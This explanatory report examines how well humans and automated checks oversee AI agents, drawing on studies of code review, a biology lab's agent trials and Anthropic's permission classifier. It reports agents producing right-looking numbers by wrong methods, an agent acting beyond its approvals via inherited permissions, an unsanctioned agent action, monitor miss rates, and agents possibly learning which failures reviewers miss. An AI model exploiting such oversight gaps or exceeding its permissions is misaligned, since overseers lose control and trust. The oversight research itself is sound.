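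Steady merge and revert rates are weak evidence that review remained as effective. A flat merge rate could mean that the code was as good as before, or that worse code was passing a more lenient review. Engineers can revert a faulty change only if somebody notices the fault and traces it to that change. Suppose the share of faulty changes rises from 4 to 6 percent, but people now find and revert half of them instead of three quarters. The revert rate stays at 3 percent. Some faults also take longer than a few weeks to appear, and others make the code harder to maintain without causing a revert.

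Reviewers treated AI-written code with at least as much care as other code. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, they found that AI-written ones received about 9 percent more human comments after the new goal and took about 20 percent longer to go from the first human review to merging. Reviewers seem to have paid less attention to each change because there was too much to review.

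*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code repositories from 224 organisations and finds that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so it may depend more on who uses AI heavily than on how reviewers treat AI-written code.

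Some projects already choose which changes to review. Among projects that merge changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 69 percent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41 percent of their restructuring changes and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For changes written by people, the rates ranged only from 8 to 14 percent. Engineers rely on tests to catch mistakes in the rest of the code, so skipping review of tests may be less safe than it looks, even though they don't run in the finished product. If an agent misunderstands a task and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass because both contain the same misunderstanding.

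### The right number from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study published by the research institute Data & Society, describes an error that more reviewers would not necessarily have caught. Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory that was testing whether AI agents could do its routine analyses. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures across the group.

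The agent's results fell within the range the scientists had set as correct. The team discovered only by reviewing the agent's method that it had used one fly to stand in for all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A second reviewer who compared the same number with the same range would have approved it too.

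Checking how agents reached an answer can take far longer than checking the answer. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A person reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them all, and a reviewer with three minutes could read about a tenth.

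A well-chosen piece of evidence can make this much quicker. In another task, an agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and he could see at a glance whether the data made sense. But the plot could still look normal if every label were one video frame out of place, which could happen because one programming language the agent might use starts counting at zero and another starts at one.

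The scientists reviewed records of the agents' work afterwards instead of watching live. They did so in a laboratory set up to evaluate agents, and probably looked more carefully than people who just want an answer. The study therefore can't show how often such errors occur, but it shows how such an error can pass a check that looks reasonable.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found a similar problem among 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same even though their success at finding defects varied considerably from task to task. As in the circuit-board robot experiment, a record of people's activity would have been a poor guide to what they noticed.

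### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Passi also co-wrote the laboratory study, so the two works are not independent.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that someone using an agent is trying to finish a task while also judging whether each action is safe. The agent produces more plans, messages and results than the user can read, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also apply Bainbridge's irony of automation to AI agents, since users get less practice as the agent does more of the work.

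Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could favour agents whose work is easy to approve. An agent might learn which failures its users are unlikely to notice.

The evidence is stronger for short-term effects than for lasting ones. Anthropic's testers became less careful as prompts accumulated within one session, but a break might have restored their attention. For lasting effects, Mitchell and colleagues draw on people's own reports and on studies of other activities, including one that measured brain activity while people wrote essays with AI. They don't cite a study that tested people's skills before and after months of overseeing agents, and they describe the feedback loop as potential.

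They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned to judge search results. They reply that search engines return results for people to evaluate, whereas agents take actions that people have to authorise while a plan is unfolding. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as the agents change.

The best reply to their argument is that careless approval is a problem, but the design of the job causes it. A person who has clicked through 50 permission requests has had little practice at judging an agent's work. The same users who accept 97 percent of those requests reject 39 percent of plans, which suggests that they still pay attention when a decision seems worth making. Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals fit this view. They recommend fewer and better-chosen approvals, breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. If such changes work, oversight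 need not wear people down. Nobody has yet shown that these changes prevent a loss of skill over months or years.

### Which earlier findings apply to AI agents?

There appears to be no published experiment that compares one person with several people reviewing the same agent's actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on AI oversight as either controlled studies of artificial checking tasks or conceptual work. Any judgment about whether a second reviewer helps with AI agents therefore has to rest on other evidence.

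In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked four groups of three experts to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They also wanted to discuss the work with other overseers. The study did not compare the accuracy of individuals and groups.

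In another small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a research paper. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers, who had no shared critique, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower range could mean that the critique helped people see the paper's true quality, or that they all repeated the critique's judgement. Ratings of a single paper can't settle which explanation is right, but they show why agreement among people who have read the same AI-written text is weak evidence that the text is right.

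The warning about dependence therefore probably applies especially to AI agents. An agent usually writes a summary of its own work, and every reviewer is likely to read that first. If the summary leaves out a step, two people who rely on it will both miss the step. Anthropic's automated check provides some indirect evidence. It is given the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Adding them made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Human reviewers may react differently, but it would be easy to test whether they too do better without the agent's account.

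The findings about rare errors seem to apply here too. Harmful actions are rare, most prompts are routine, and testers missed more dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones. The low-prevalence effect, the vigilance decrement, or a habit of clicking would each produce this pattern. The remedies differ, since a break helps a tired reviewer, but changing a habit may require more frequent errors or fewer prompts.

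Unclear ownership is less of a problem when one person runs one agent, because that person clearly has to answer the prompt. It is more likely when a team receives the agent's work, because members can leave the checking to each other or to an AI reviewer. The fall in human review at He and colleagues' company is consistent with this, but the extra workload could also explain it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that organisations must explicitly assign people to oversight. Replacing the second person with a second agent might not avoid the problem. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) examines diffusion of responsibility among AI agents that work together.

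Limits agreed in advance may work better for AI agents than for pilots, who usually land even when they have breached the stabilised-approach limits and should go around. Software can enforce a limit without relying on anyone's willingness to speak up. Anthropic's automated check returns control to the user after blocking three actions in a row or 20 in one session. But people can switch the limits off. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had either used a mode that skips permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. An organisation that wants its limits to stay in force therefore has to decide who may change them, and this should preferably not be the person waiting for the agent to finish.

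### What to hold, what to sample and what to check twice

A hold is most useful for actions that nobody can undo. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human maintainer's refusal stopped an unsanctioned action by an AI agent, which shows that a hold can work but not how often. A hold also has to cover every route to the action. According to the account that Amazon disputes, Kiro acted without its usual two approvals because it had inherited an engineer's permissions. A hold on irreversible actions would not have stopped the agent that measured only one fly, because the scientists could reverse anything its analysis changed.

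Automated first checks have the most direct evidence. An early version of Anthropic's check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic warns against using the check in place of careful human review of critical systems.

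Such a check can also make the human reviewer's job easier. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions an hour in the example is dangerous. At these error rates, the check would block about four harmless actions an hour and catch the dangerous one 83 percent of the time. If a person reviewed only the blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in 1,000. The reviewer would have more time for each and more reason to expect a problem. But like the second screener at an airport, the reviewer would never see the dangerous actions the check missed.

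How much a person adds to an automated check depends on what the person does. Testers who clicked through prompts caught almost nothing that the machine had missed. In *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), which covers full reviews of 72 data-analysis projects, people raised five to nine issues per project that none of the AI reviewers mentioned. The simplest AI reviewer raised six or seven major issues that the human reviewer did not. Some of these may have been unimportant or wrong, but people and AI clearly found different problems. Two AI systems may overlap more. *Beyond accuracy* cautions that agreement between versions of one family of models is not independent evidence.

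Automated review can also affect what happens to a change without showing whether the change is correct. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that GitHub's AI reviewer was associated with a 4.2 percent higher rate of merging at any given moment, but a 21.5 percent lower rate for pull requests written by bots. Merging rates cannot show whether bots' work merged more slowly because the reviewer found more faults in it or because people were more reluctant to accept it.

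A blinded second review takes a lot of staff time, so it makes most sense for the few held actions that could do serious harm. The second reviewer would start from the original request and the record of what the agent did, without seeing the agent's summary or the first reviewer's verdict. Ideally, this person would not have worked with the agent and would gain nothing from a quick approval. Software can hide the first verdict, as it can in breast screening. The evidence for blinding comes from other kinds of work and from Anthropic's test of its automated check, because no trial has tested blinding with people reviewing agents.

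The review also needs a named owner. At Meta, naming one code reviewer shortened the wait but did not necessarily improve the review. For AI agents, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt the work, withdraw the agent's access or order it to start again, and give those people time for the job. An owner with 400 other requests waiting can refuse one but has little time to judge whether they should.

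Sampling suits errors that are reversible and likely to recur. If reviewers examine a random 5 percent of actions afterwards, and recognise the error whenever they see it, they have about an even chance of finding it by the time the agent has made it 14 times, and a 95 percent chance by the 59th. Sampling could therefore reveal an agent that keeps using the wrong method, but it cannot prevent a single disastrous deletion. The sample should include actions that the automated check allowed, so that reviewers can find out what the check misses.

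Organisations can measure how well their own reviewers perform by planting known errors, as Anthropic did in its experiment. An organisation that assumes its reviewers catch 70 percent of errors can plant 100 and may find that they catch closer to 14. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using a missed error as a signal for a break, a change of task or retraining, but they warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes a way to assess whether an agent is ready for use, in which the success rate of human review is measured or at least stated openly as an assumption. It cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.
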